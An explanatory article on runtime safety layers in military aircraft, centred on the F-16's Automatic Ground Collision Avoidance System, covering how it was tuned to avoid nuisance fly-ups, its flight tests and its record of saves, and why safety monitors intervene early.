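# Nuisance activations and the pressure to disable runtime safety layers in military systems

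## What a runtime safety layer is and what counts as a nuisance activation

A runtime safety layer is the part of a control system that supervises a pilot or an automatic controller during operation and takes over when a defined harm, such as a crash into the ground, is close. Engineers usually call the technique runtime assurance and have applied it to aircraft, cars, spacecraft and walking robots. Because the layer has one narrow job, its designers can keep it simple enough to check thoroughly, even when the software it supervises is as complex as the mission requires.

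A nuisance activation is an intervention that the operator judges unnecessary or too early, whether or not a real danger existed. Nuisance activations matter because people may respond by cancelling the intervention, changing the settings, or switching the layer off and losing its protection. The problem is acute in military flying, where pilots deliberately fly low and manoeuvre hard, close to the limits at which a safety layer acts.

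The main example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which takes control of a fighter about to hit the ground and then returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed it to reduce controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often while disoriented, distracted or unconscious. Weber, writing for the laboratory, put such crashes at 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. The system entered service on F-16s in autumn 2014. In its recovery manoeuvre, the fly-up, it rolls the aircraft to wings level and then pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g,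 and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto-GCAS pulled it out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system and credited it with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Navy will begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

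### How the layer takes over and hands back

The primary controller is the pilot, autopilot or AI system that normally flies the aircraft. The safety layer passes the controller's commands through unchanged unless it detects danger. In an ordinary F-16, the primary controller is a human. In July, D'Urso (2026) reported in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* that DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and the US Air Force are flight-testing F-16s that can fly under AI control with a human supervising.

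The rest of the layer can work the same way in either case, because it checks the aircraft's state and the commands regardless of how the primary controller produced them. Hobbs and colleagues see a large practical advantage in this, because engineers can change the primary controller without verifying the layer again. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) considered runtime assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers such as neural networks. Civil avionics must keep catastrophic faults down to roughly one in a billion, and engineers could not yet prove the necessary properties of a neural network directly. The layer adds confidence, but there must still be some reason to trust the primary controller itself.

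The monitor compares the aircraft's present state with a limit. In some systems, engineers calculate that limit in advance. Auto-GCAS recomputes it in flight. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a fly-up began now, looks up the terrain under that path in an onboard elevation database, and checks whether the path comes within a set clearance of the ground. Because it checks this escape path rather than the pilot's present course, a pilot can dive toward a mountain without triggering a fly-up as long as one would still clear the mountain.

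When a monitor predicts danger, separate logic decides whether to switch control. That logic also takes in reports of failed sensors and of situations in which a violent manoeuvre would do damage. For instance, Auto-GCAS will not start a fly-up during aerial refuelling or landing, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Separate logic also helps when several monitors run side by side. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a NASA design for small aircraft in which a single component ranks the monitors' requests for control, so that only one can command the aircraft at a time.

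When the safety layer intervenes, it replaces the primary controller's commands with a fallback, which is a simple, trusted action or controller. On the Boeing 777, according to *Certified Control* (2021), a complex controller runs alongside a secondary one that uses control laws from the older 747 and keeps the aircraft within the limits of that earlier design. The F-16 has a single fallback, the fly-up, which suits an aircraft with high thrust for its weight. Slower aircraft climb less well but turn tightly. According to the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, their systems choose among at least three manoeuvres: a straight climb and a climbing turn to either side. A common rule is to wait until only one of these would still work, and then fly that one.

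Some newer layers blend commands instead of switching between them. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that mixes the pilot's commands with the fallback's, using a weight that runs from 0, which leaves the pilot's commands unchanged, to 1, which gives the fallback full control. The researchers tested it on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in fourteen scenarios over five flights, with limits on g-load, altitude and position. The aircraft stayed within the limits every time, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. Blending makes an intervention less abrupt, but the intervention has to begin earlier than a last-moment switch would. Fourteen scenarios are also too few to show whether pilots in ordinary service would find blending less of a nuisance.

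Safety layers differ in when they return control. Auto-GCAS holds the fly-up until the aircraft is on a course that clears the terrain, and it is required to stop as soon as that happens. Other layers keep control until a person resets them. A designer can also have the layer release control as soon as its limit condition no longer holds, but it may then switch on and off repeatedly near the boundary.

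### The recoverable set and its margin

A runtime safety layer must intervene while its fallback can still work. The recoverable set is the set of all states from which the fallback can succeed. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car driving at a wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour has not crashed yet, but it cannot stop in time, so it is already outside the recoverable set.

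A car with speed *v* and braking deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. With hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, that is about 125 metres at 100 miles per hour and about 31 metres at 50. This stopping distance sets the boundary, so the boundary changes with speed, and a monitor that measured only distance would put it in the wrong place.

A monitor that braked at exactly 125 metres would stop the car in time under ideal conditions, but on a wet road, or with a small error in the measured distance, the car would hit the wall. Engineers therefore draw the switching line inside the boundary, say at 150 metres. This extra margin for uncertainty is called conservatism, and it makes the layer intervene before it strictly must. At 100 miles per hour the car covers the extra 25 metres in a little over half a second. That is enough to annoy a driver who planned to brake at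 140 metres and would have stopped safely, because the car brakes first.

For the F-16, the fly-up corresponds to the brakes and the terrain to the wall. The recoverable set contains every combination of height, speed, dive angle and bank from which the aircraft can clear the ground by rolling upright and pulling 5 g. A weaker fallback makes the set smaller, so an aircraft that climbs poorly has to begin its escape sooner.

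The safety guarantee therefore applies only if the system starts in the recoverable set, the assumptions behind the monitor's predictions hold, the monitor is active, and the fallback can run until the danger has passed. Under those conditions, control theorists can prove that no command from the primary controller will carry the system into the harm. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a proof about a model of the aircraft is invalid once the real aircraft departs significantly from the model. Auto-GCAS is also designed not to act at very low speed, at an excessively high angle between wing and airflow, and in the refuelling, landing and failure cases already mentioned, so every pilot flies some part of every sortie without it.

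### Needed trips, false trips, early trips and missed hazards

A trip, or activation, is a single intervention by the layer. Most of the time there is no hazard and the layer does nothing. The remaining cases have four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Real hazard? | What the layer does | Likely view of an alert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed trip | Yes | Intervenes after an alert pilot would have acted | A rescue |
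| Needed but early trip | Yes | Intervenes while the pilot still has comfortable time to act | A nuisance |
| False trip | No | Intervenes anyway | A nuisance, and possibly a danger in itself |
| Missed hazard | Yes | Does not intervene in time | A failure, if the pilot survives to report it |

Statisticians would call the false trip a false positive and the missed hazard a false negative. The early trip has no category of its own in that scheme, and it is the case in which pilot and engineer can disagree while both are right. The monitor has data on height, speed and attitude but not on what the pilot intends. A pilot who is diving at a target and plans to pull out in one second knows that the danger is about to end. A trip at that moment is correct given the aircraft's path, but it interrupts the pilot's plan, perhaps in the middle of an attack. The designers of Auto-GCAS therefore defined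 nuisance in terms of the pilot's behaviour. They count a fly-up as nuisance-free if it comes after an aware pilot would already have manoeuvred to avoid the collision.

Other definitions classify the cases differently, which matters when comparing figures. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), guidance on cockpit warnings in transport aircraft, classifies alerts by cause. A false alert comes from a failure of the alerting system or its sensor, while a nuisance alert comes from a system that is working as designed in a situation where the alert is inappropriate or unnecessary. If a ground-collision system that is working properly trips on a normal landing approach, the event resembles a nuisance alert under the FAA's definitions, but it is also a false trip because no hazard was present.

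A system can protect aircraft well and still activate often without need. Hook and colleagues simulated more than 60,000 flight conditions and found that the NASA system protected the aircraft in 98.45 percent of them. To estimate nuisance activations, they used position broadcasts from real flights of the Cessna 172, a small propeller aeroplane, around Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles County, and calculated whether the system would have activated had it been aboard. It would have activated needlessly at least once on 34 percent of the flights, mostly near airports. Many of those pilots were deliberately flying towards the ground to practise repeated landings or emergency procedures. The estimate is rough because the researchers left out wind and had to reconstruct bank angle from broadcasts that give position and velocity at most about once a second. But even at half that rate, the system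 would take control needlessly on about one flight in six.

How many false activations are tolerable depends on the harm each kind of error does. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto-GCAS with lift doors. Doors that fail to detect a person can injure someone, while doors that react to nothing delay people, who can usually take the stairs, so designers accept false alarms to avoid misses. A needless fly-up can spoil a fighter's mission, so the acceptable rate is very low. During psychological research on Auto-GCAS, one pilot predicted that a single false fly-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, but one pilot's prediction doesn't show how often this would happen.

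### Override, threshold widening and inhibit

People can weaken a safety layer in three ways, which differ in how long the effect lasts and in who usually does it.

An override is an operator's cancellation of one trip, after which the layer remains available for the next. For example, F-16 pilots can interrupt a fly-up in progress, which the designers required as part of doing no harm. Because the interrupted fly-up has not completed the recovery, the pilot has to rely on their own judgement to avoid the ground until the layer trips again.

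Threshold widening means changing the settings so that the layer intervenes later or less often. Engineers usually make the change, and it applies to every flight until someone reverses it. It reduces the safety margin, and if the margin gets too small, the fallback starts too late to work. Within limits this is ordinary tuning, and Auto-GCAS lets the pilot do a small part of it. The pilot can switch from the normal mode to a "min" mode for low-level flying, which cuts the safety buffers to avoid nuisance fly-ups but gives less protection. Hobbs and Li list this kind of adjustability among the design principles that contribute to safety, reasoning that what counts as a nuisance differs from mission to mission.

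An inhibit, or bypass, switches off all or part of the layer for a period. Typically a commander decides to use one for a mission or a longer period of operations, although F-16 pilots also have an off switch. During an inhibit, the monitor is inactive and its guarantee no longer holds, even for hazards unrelated to the reason for the inhibit. However, Hobbs and colleagues report that being able to turn Auto-GCAS off was important in winning pilots' trust.

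Designers also build in automatic inhibits. The FAA VAIL Project describes a system that inhibits itself when it cannot verify the attitude its sensors report, because a recovery based on a wrong attitude could fly the aircraft into the ground. The NASA system that Hook and colleagues tested suppresses trips inside rectangles drawn around runways. In one month of flight data, this raised the share of flights with no trips from 40 to 66 percent, but it would also suppress a trip for a real hazard inside a rectangle.

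The FAA likewise distinguishes silencing a cockpit alert that is already showing from inhibiting one in advance, and it sets different safeguards for each. Crews must not be able to silence a faulty alert by accident or habitual reflex, and pulling a circuit breaker is not acceptable as the primary way to do so. When a crew inhibits an alert by hand, a clear indication should stay visible until the inhibit ends.

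The indication matters because an inhibit leaves little other evidence. Auto-GCAS has to record data on every fly-up, so engineers can study and correct unwanted ones. An inhibited system produces no fly-ups to record. If a squadron has few activations, an investigator cannot tell from the activation records alone whether its system is well tuned or its pilots have switched it off.

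## How Auto-GCAS was designed not to interfere with normal flying

Before Auto-GCAS, fighters carried systems that warned pilots of approaching ground but left the recovery to them. These systems gave so many needless warnings that pilots quickly learned to ignore them or turned the systems off entirely. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, identified this as the technology's main limitation. By then, the US Air Force had been working on ground-collision avoidance for about a decade, and flying into the ground was still its leading cause of aircraft losses.

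Between 1992 and 2004, the Air Force had 34 such accidents in F-16s, with 24 deaths (Fabara, 2012, *Keeping the warfighter safe*). In 2005 and 2006, a Pentagon safety council examined the case for automatic recovery in fighters and found that the accident rate had not changed despite numerous new warning systems (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2011, *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*).

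Part of the problem is that a warning has to come early enough for the pilot to hear it, understand it and start a recovery. That is too early for an alert pilot who is about to pull out anyway. A warning is also useless to a pilot who is unconscious. Loss of consciousness from high g lasts 12 seconds on average, with another 15 seconds to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). A system that flies the recovery itself does not have to allow for the pilot's reaction time, so it can wait longer, and it still works when the pilot can't respond.

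But a needless automatic recovery is more disruptive than a needless warning, which the pilot can ignore, because the 5 g pull takes the aircraft off its course. The engineers therefore had to work out when pilots would accept a recovery before finishing the system.

The team began developing Auto-GCAS in 1984 on a research F-16, the AFTI/F-16. Their first version covered only part of the aircraft's range of flight and sensed the ground with a radar altimeter, which measures height above the terrain below. Between 1990 and 1992 they replaced the altimeter with a digital terrain map. By 1996 the Air Force had run out of money for the work, and the team looked for partners abroad. Sweden joined, and in 1997 the partners flew their first joint tests to find out when pilots consider a recovery too early. The team first flew a version covering the full range of flight in 1998.

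### Three rules, with collision avoidance last

The designers followed three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* gives the Air Force's fuller wording. To do no harm, the system must not put the aircraft out of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or create a dangerous situation. To avoid impeding the pilot, it must stay in the background during low-level flight, ground attack, air combat and close formation. The requirement to steer the aircraft away from the ground comes last.

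The ranking settles what happens when the rules conflict, though it seems the wrong way round for a collision avoidance system. Suppose a navigation sensor fails while an aircraft is diving. A fly-up based on wrong data might save the pilot, or it might fly a healthy aircraft into a hill. *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, a briefing by Skoog, NASA's manager for the project, states the resulting criterion that the system should manoeuvre only with reasonable certainty that doing so will not make things worse. If the system cannot meet that standard, it does nothing, even though the pilot may then crash.

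The second rule restricts the safety margin. Engineers who are unsure of their terrain map would normally make the system pull up earlier. That would save more aircraft when the map is wrong, but it would also cause more early fly-ups when the map is right. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011) ranks preventing a nuisance warning above recovering the aircraft, so the engineers could not just keep adding margin. They had to make the map, the navigation or the prediction more accurate, or accept that the system would fail to prevent some crashes.

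The justification is that pilots can turn the system off. Imagine one system that prevents 98 percent of ground collisions when it is on, and another that prevents 90 percent but never annoys pilots, so they always leave it on. If the risk is the same in every hour of flight, the first system loses its advantage once pilots switch it off for more than about 8 percent of their flying. In practice the threshold would probably be lower, because pilots have more reason to switch it off near the ground, where they need it most.

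Hobbs and colleagues report that the ranking proved critical to acceptance of the system. That is believable, given what pilots had done with the warning systems, but nobody fielded a version with the order reversed, so there is no direct comparison. The approach did carry over to the F-35. When that aircraft began its own Auto-GCAS test flights, the test director, Tucker Hamilton, again put doing no harm first and then mentioned checking for nuisance problems, according to AFRL's *F-35s begin Auto GCAS test flights*. (AFRL is the Air Force Research Laboratory.)

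### From terrain map to fly-up

To check whether an immediate fly-up would clear the ground, Auto-GCAS needs the aircraft's position, a description of the terrain ahead and a predicted escape path.

The system uses the aircraft's navigation system to locate it on a digital terrain map, then scans the part of the map that the aircraft could reach. The scanned area varies in shape, and Skoog's briefing shows narrow fans, wide fans and a circle. A turning aircraft could end up over a broader area than one flying straight, so a narrow strip of map would not always be enough.

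Next, the system reduces the scanned terrain to a two-dimensional profile of height against distance. It divides the area into bands by distance from the aircraft and keeps only the highest point in each band. The system can compare this profile with the flight path quickly, but the profile leaves out how far left or right each point lies, so a peak at the edge of the scan counts as though it were directly in the aircraft's way.

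The predicted recovery path has three parts:

- **Delay.** The system carries the aircraft's present motion forward for the time before the recovery takes effect. In a steep dive, the aircraft loses a lot of height in this phase.
- **Manoeuvre.** A three-dimensional model of the autopilot predicts the roll to wings level and the 5 g pull. An inverted aircraft has further to roll than an upright one, so it needs more height.
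- **After the manoeuvre.** The system extends the path as a climb, to check that the aircraft will also clear higher ground further on.

The prediction accounts for the aircraft's mass, available thrust and payload, because a heavily loaded fighter follows a different path from a light one.

The system then compares the path with the terrain profile, adding buffers for uncertainty. The pilot keeps control as long as the path stays above the profile. As soon as they touch, the system checks that its data are sound, commands the fly-up and notifies the pilot. It returns control once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

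According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers added hardware and software tests to catch single faults, such as a failed inertial navigation system, that could make Auto-GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

Auto-GCAS follows the terrain on the F-16 and F-35. On the F-22, the pilot instead sets a minimum altitude, which the system treats as an artificial floor, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. A fixed floor is simpler, but it cannot distinguish a safe flight through a valley from a dangerous descent towards a mountain.

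### How engineers measured the nuisance budget

The engineers needed a number to program the rule against impeding pilots, so they asked pilots to fly towards terrain and start a recovery when they reached their own comfort limit. The pilots repeated this at different speeds, dive angles, bank angles and g-loads. Niedober and colleagues date these flights to 1997, as part of the work with Sweden, while Hobbs and colleagues date the study to 1995.

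After each run, the pilots rated their anxiety at the moment they started the recovery. The ratings helped the engineers spot runs in which the recorded moment did not match the pilot's intention. A pilot who meant to recover at the comfort limit might have reacted late and found the run alarming, or started early and felt no pressure. Pilots also rated the timing of the recovery and how precise and aggressive it was.

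The engineers then compared the moments the pilots chose with the last moment at which a recovery could work. They measured the difference in seconds, as available reaction time. An aircraft that began its recovery with zero seconds left would barely clear the ground.

The pilots' limits were about 1.5 seconds. A fly-up that begins with less than 1.5 seconds remaining does not feel premature to an alert pilot, while an earlier one is likely to be a nuisance. The nuisance budget therefore runs from 1.5 seconds down to zero. Lyons, Ho and colleagues later interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015) and found that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms.

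One weakness of the method is that pilots flying at a mountain for an experiment are paying attention to it, while a pilot attacking a target may be less aware of the ground or willing to go lower. Test pilots may also have different limits from ordinary squadron pilots. However, the study measured what pilots did in a real aircraft close to real terrain, which is better evidence than asking them in an office how late they would like the system to act.

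### Why the engineers used time instead of height

Earlier efforts to define a nuisance used height above the ground, but the same height can be safe in one dive and fatal in another.

A simplified calculation shows how large the difference is. Take an aircraft with its wings already level, flying at speed *v* in a dive at angle γ. If its speed stays constant and it goes straight into a 5 g pull, the height it loses before levelling off is:

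(*v*²/*g*) × ln[(5 − cos γ)/4]

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the results at 500 knots and the extra height the aircraft would lose if it continued its dive for 1.5 seconds before pulling.

| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull | Height lost in 1.5 seconds before it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | About 80 feet | About 220 feet | About 300 feet |
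| 60 degrees | About 2,600 feet | About 1,100 feet | About 3,700 feet |

A system set to act at 3,700 feet would suit the steep dive but make low-level flying impossible. One set to act at 300 feet would suit the shallow dive but act far too late in the steep one. The real figures would be larger, because an aircraft needs time to roll and build up g, but the comparison would hold. If the margin is measured in time instead, 1.5 seconds means the pilot has that long left in either dive.

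Niedober and colleagues report that a recovery must be aggressive as well as timely to be acceptable. An aggressive recovery uses a large part of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre. A timely one starts late enough not to be a nuisance but early enough to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

The two conditions depend on each other. A 2 g pull would be more comfortable than a 5 g pull, but it would need much more room and so would have to start earlier. An alert pilot planning a hard pull at the last moment would find that recovery premature. The fly-up works partly because it resembles what a fighter pilot would do anyway.

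According to Niedober and colleagues, pilots judge the best way out using a mental model of how hard their aircraft can turn and climb, and add a margin if they are uncertain, for example in turbulence or poor visibility. Auto-GCAS does much the same calculation. The recovery manoeuvre already accounts for differences between aircraft, so the researchers concluded that the time limit could stay the same for all of them. This makes the design easier to reuse, but an aircraft with a much weaker climb still needs its own manoeuvres and tests.

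### What the 1.5 seconds have to cover

The 1.5 seconds also became the algorithm's error budget. The system must begin its recovery early enough to allow for errors in the terrain map, the aircraft's position and the predicted path. If those errors together require more than 1.5 seconds of margin, the engineers must either accept nuisance fly-ups or reduce the margin and risk the aircraft hitting the ground.

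A terrain map accurate enough for a steep dive can still cause trouble in low, shallow flight, because the same map error shifts the estimated time to impact more when the aircraft descends slowly. In the 60-degree dive above, the aircraft descends at about 730 feet per second, so a 100-foot error shifts the estimate by about 0.14 seconds. In the 10-degree dive, it descends at only about 150 feet per second, and the same error shifts the estimate by nearly 0.7 seconds, almost half the budget.

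This is why Auto-GCAS requires the map's resolution and accuracy to support nuisance-free operation as well as safety. It is also why the first objective of the later flight tests was to measure how much the navigation system, the terrain data and the autopilot each contributed to the total error.

### Flight tests down to 1.5 seconds

The AFTI/F-16 had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries, with over 40 evaluation pilots, before the final research programme began. According to Skoog, the system saved that test aircraft from a crash in 1995. The remaining task was to move the technology into an ordinary F-16 that the Air Force could field.

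The new tests began in 2009 on a two-seat F-16D. Skoog's plan covered speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum, dives of up to 90 degrees, and upright and inverted flight. The team also varied the terrain and the loads under the wings. It set aside blocks of flights to test for nuisance fly-ups, starting with set manoeuvres and moving on to less structured flying.

Diving at the ground to test a system that might fail is dangerous, so the team reduced the safety margin in steps. Engineers simulated every run first. On the initial runs over smooth terrain, the recovery had to start with at least 4 seconds of available reaction time. For selected runs that recreated accidents, the team could then reduce this minimum to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds. The crew stopped the sequence if they reached their own comfort limit.

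Test runs over mountains needed close supervision. On a typical run, the pilot aimed the aircraft at a peak, confirmed that Auto-GCAS was active and listened to a countdown from the control room. Engineers on the ground monitored altitude, dive angle, bank, airspeed and the state of the system. If they called an abort before the fly-up began, the pilot started a separate recovery with the gun trigger and also pulled up by hand. After a successful fly-up, the crew cleared the peak and then rated the recovery.

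The smooth-terrain runs had a floor of 1.5 seconds, which is also the point at which a recovery stops being a nuisance. They therefore did not test the last second and a half, when pilots would be least likely to complain about a recovery but an error would be most likely to cause a crash.

The 103 research flights ended in 2010, after more than 141 flight hours and over 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010). Shapiro gives the number of recoveries as 1,670 and reports no failures. Fabara puts the total at more than 2,000, without explaining the difference.

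On the last flight, the crew flew low over desert and through the peaks and canyons of the Sierra Nevada to look for nuisance fly-ups. Charles Canney, a Lockheed engineer on board, described seeing dirt kicked up from the desert floor without a single nuisance activation. Canney had worked on the design since 1989, so his account is not independent. The test was still demanding, because the aircraft flew low enough that a simple height limit would have triggered constantly.

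The recovery total is strong evidence that the fly-up works when the system commands it, but weaker evidence about nuisances, because the team provoked most of those recoveries on purpose. Even if all 141 hours had been ordinary flying without a nuisance fly-up, they could have ruled out only rates above roughly one in 47 hours, at 95 percent confidence. A fleet of 600 aircraft accumulates 141 hours when each aircraft flies for about 15 minutes, so problems too rare to show up in the tests could still be common across the fleet.

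Fabara reports that engineers kept making minor changes after 2010 to the predicted paths, recoveries, altitude buffers and pilot's controls, to protect more of the aircraft's range of flight and to reduce nuisance activations.

The US Navy has since tested for the same problem on its older F/A-18 Hornets, which use a related system. One squadron made 16 flights over flat desert and mountains to ensure that the system did not activate falsely, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025). Another made 32 flights to examine dives and recoveries.

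### Requirements that protect normal flying

Good timing does not cover situations such as landing, when an aircraft is meant to reach the ground, or refuelling, when it flies very close to a tanker. For these cases the designers relied on the exclusions and pilot controls already mentioned, each of which leaves some gap in the protection. Hobbs and colleagues list them under the three rules.

| Requirement | Rule | What the pilot gives up |
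|---|---|---|
| No fly-up during landing | Do not interfere | Protection against hitting the ground on the approach |
| No fly-up during aerial refuelling | Do no harm | Protection while flying with the tanker |
| No fly-up at very low speed or an excessive angle to the airflow | Do no harm | Protection when the aircraft may be unable to complete the manoeuvre |
| Pilot can interrupt a fly-up | Do no harm | The rest of the recovery, if the pilot has misjudged the danger |
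| Pilot can select the protection level | Do not interfere | Some of the safety buffer, in the "min" mode for low-level flying |
| Pilot can turn the system off | Do not interfere | All automatic protection until someone turns it back on |

The pilot's ability to interrupt a fly-up counts as a protection against harm because the system may be wrong. For example, a pilot who sees another aircraft above may have good reason not to pull up. But a disoriented pilot may also feel certain that a correct fly-up is wrong and interrupt it. The designers accepted that risk so that the pilot would have the final decision.

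Pilots who realize they are disoriented can also start a recovery themselves with the Pilot Activated Recovery System, which has the autopilot return the aircraft to safe flight. Whitcomb and colleagues write that engineers can also use this function to develop nuisance criteria.

Finally, the designers let pilots see a fly-up coming. Two chevrons on the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot, move towards each other as the aircraft approaches the point of activation. Test pilots told Lyons and colleagues that this helped them anticipate the system. A pilot who sees the chevrons closing can pull up a little sooner and avoid the fly-up.

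The same display could encourage risk-taking. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they can fly, or might rely on Auto-GCAS to save them. The design assumes pilots fly as they did before the system. If they fly closer to the ground because of it, they will trigger more fly-ups and lose some of the safety it was meant to add.

### The 98 percent figure and the aircraft saved

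The widely quoted 98 percent success rate for Auto-GCAS is a design figure, according to Lyons and colleagues. The engineers intended the system to prevent up to 98 percent of the ground collisions in the historical record. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* similarly states that the system can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths from such crashes. Neither figure was measured in squadron service, and neither applies when a pilot has switched the system off.

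Auto-GCAS nevertheless has a good record in service. Shapiro reported four saves by May 2016, less than two years after the system entered service. AFRL later counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved, the most recent in July 2020. The latest count, reported by NEWSru.co.il on December 2, 2026, is at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* specifies that all 12 aircraft were F-16s.

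The December 2026 count may be out of date. According to The Aviationist, the US Air Force had already credited the system with saving 12 F-16s in 2022, so either no further F-16 saves were confirmed in the next four years or the public total has not been updated. In 2012 the Air Force expected the system to save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet, and it has already saved more than 10 people.

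These totals leave out the F-22. The Air Force Safety Center credits Auto-GCAS with three F-22 saves, but Lockheed Martin recognises only one, following a separate Defense Department review. Popular Science describes all three cases. In the one both organisations count, over Alaska in June 2020, a disoriented pilot had rolled past 90 degrees and was descending at about 600 miles per hour. The system recovered the aircraft about 2,600 feet above the ground.

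A December 2016 case is less clear. An F-22 was descending towards the Gulf of Mexico at 9,400 feet per minute when an alert sounded at 1,540 feet, about ten seconds from the water. The pilot recovered without an automatic fly-up. The Safety Center counted this as a save because the pilot was disoriented and had not noticed the descent. In the third case, over the Pacific in March 2021, the system did take control after a pilot dived towards the water while looking for another aircraft.

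Investigators have to decide what the pilot would have done without the system before they can call any of these events a save. This is fairly easy when the pilot is unconscious but harder when the pilot is awake. They have to make the same judgement to tell a needed fly-up from an early one.

The evidence that Auto-GCAS saves pilots in service still comes almost entirely from the F-16. The system reached the F-35 in 2019, and nearly all of the US Air Force's F-35As had it by April 2022, but neither Lockheed Martin's total nor the Air Force's 2022 count includes an F-35. The F-35 programme office expects the system to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the fleet.

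## Why safety monitors intervene too early or without cause

Auto-GCAS can leave the pilot in control until the last 1.5 seconds because its engineers kept the errors in its map, navigation and predictions small. A monitor with larger errors needs more margin, which takes away height or distance that the pilot could have used safely.

### What a small time margin costs in a dive

Take a fighter diving at 30 degrees at 250 metres per second (about 490 knots), with its wings already level. During a pull of *n* g, the dive angle γ shrinks at a rate of (*g*/*v*)(*n* − cos γ), while the aircraft loses height at a rate of *v* sin γ. Dividing the second rate by the first and integrating over the whole pull gives the height lost, in a general form of the formula used earlier for a 5 g pull:

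(*v*²/*g*) × ln[(*n* − cos γ)/(*n* − 1)]

For a 5 g pull, this comes to about 210 metres. The aircraft is descending at 125 metres per second, so a monitor that triggers 1.5 seconds earlier starts the recovery about 190 metres higher. The pilot then loses the use of the bottom 400 metres instead of the bottom 210.

This calculation, like the earlier one, assumes constant speed, no roll and an instant 5 g. In a real recovery, the margin would be a smaller share of the total height, but it would still add about 190 metres.

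### Where the margin comes from

A monitor has to trip early enough to allow for errors in its navigation and terrain data. If the terrain map could be 30 metres too low, the monitor has to trip 30 metres higher, which is about a quarter of a second earlier in the example dive. Engineers can choose the direction of some of these errors. The compressed map in NASA's system for light aircraft sets each tile above all the ground it represents, so compression can cause early trips but not late ones. Hook and colleagues compared this map with a detailed government survey and found that it was typically about 15 feet too high.

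Sensor noise causes false trips because a monitor checks readings against a limit so often that even very rare bad readings will eventually cross it. Suppose one reading in 100,000 is bad enough to cause a false trip. A monitor that checks once a second makes 3,600 checks an hour, so if the errors are independent, about 3.5 percent of flight hours will contain a false trip. Engineers can reduce this rate by averaging several readings or waiting for two bad ones in a row, but the monitor then reacts later to a real danger, and they have to add margin to make up for the delay.

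Measuring, computing and moving the controls all take time, and in the example dive the aircraft loses 12.5 metres every tenth of a second. The NASA system checked for danger once a second in the simulations, so an aircraft could cross the limit just after one check and go undetected for almost a second. Designers have to set the limit early enough to allow for this delay.

Human delay is usually longer. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) worked through the US standard for terrain warnings in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a proposal for certifying automatic recovery in light aircraft. An aircraft cruising over terrain and descending at 2,000 feet per minute must get a warning before it drops to 317 feet above the ground. That figure is made up of 200 feet of required clearance, about 100 feet for a three-second pilot delay, and about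 17 feet for the pull-up.

The fixed 200 feet also makes the warning come much earlier in a shallow descent. At 2,000 feet per minute, the standard requires a warning at least 9 seconds before the last moment for a recovery, compared with 51 seconds at 250 feet per minute.

**Worst-case disturbances.** A monitor's prediction can be wrong if its model is inaccurate. Hobbs and colleagues describe replacing the single predicted path with a model that includes the ways the real system might depart from it. To keep its safety guarantee, the monitor must then intervene if any outcome the model allows ends in a crash, however unlikely that outcome is.

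For example, when Hook and colleagues tested the NASA system's path predictions, straight climbs stayed within tolerance in all winds. In turning climbs, winds above 10 knots pushed the aircraft outside the tolerance, by as much as 200 feet in a 30-knot wind. A designer could allow for this drift by having the system check a wider strip of terrain, but on a calm day it would then activate for hills the aircraft would not reach.

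Another pilot's choices are harder to bound than the wind. An aircraft that can accelerate at 5 g in any direction could be about 25 metres from its expected position after one second, 100 metres after two and 220 metres after three. To keep two aircraft 30 metres apart, a monitor that looks three seconds ahead and allows for the worst case has to treat everything within about 250 metres of the other aircraft's expected position as dangerous, which rules out close formation. Designers can assume that a wingman will cooperate, but they can't assume that of an enemy pilot.

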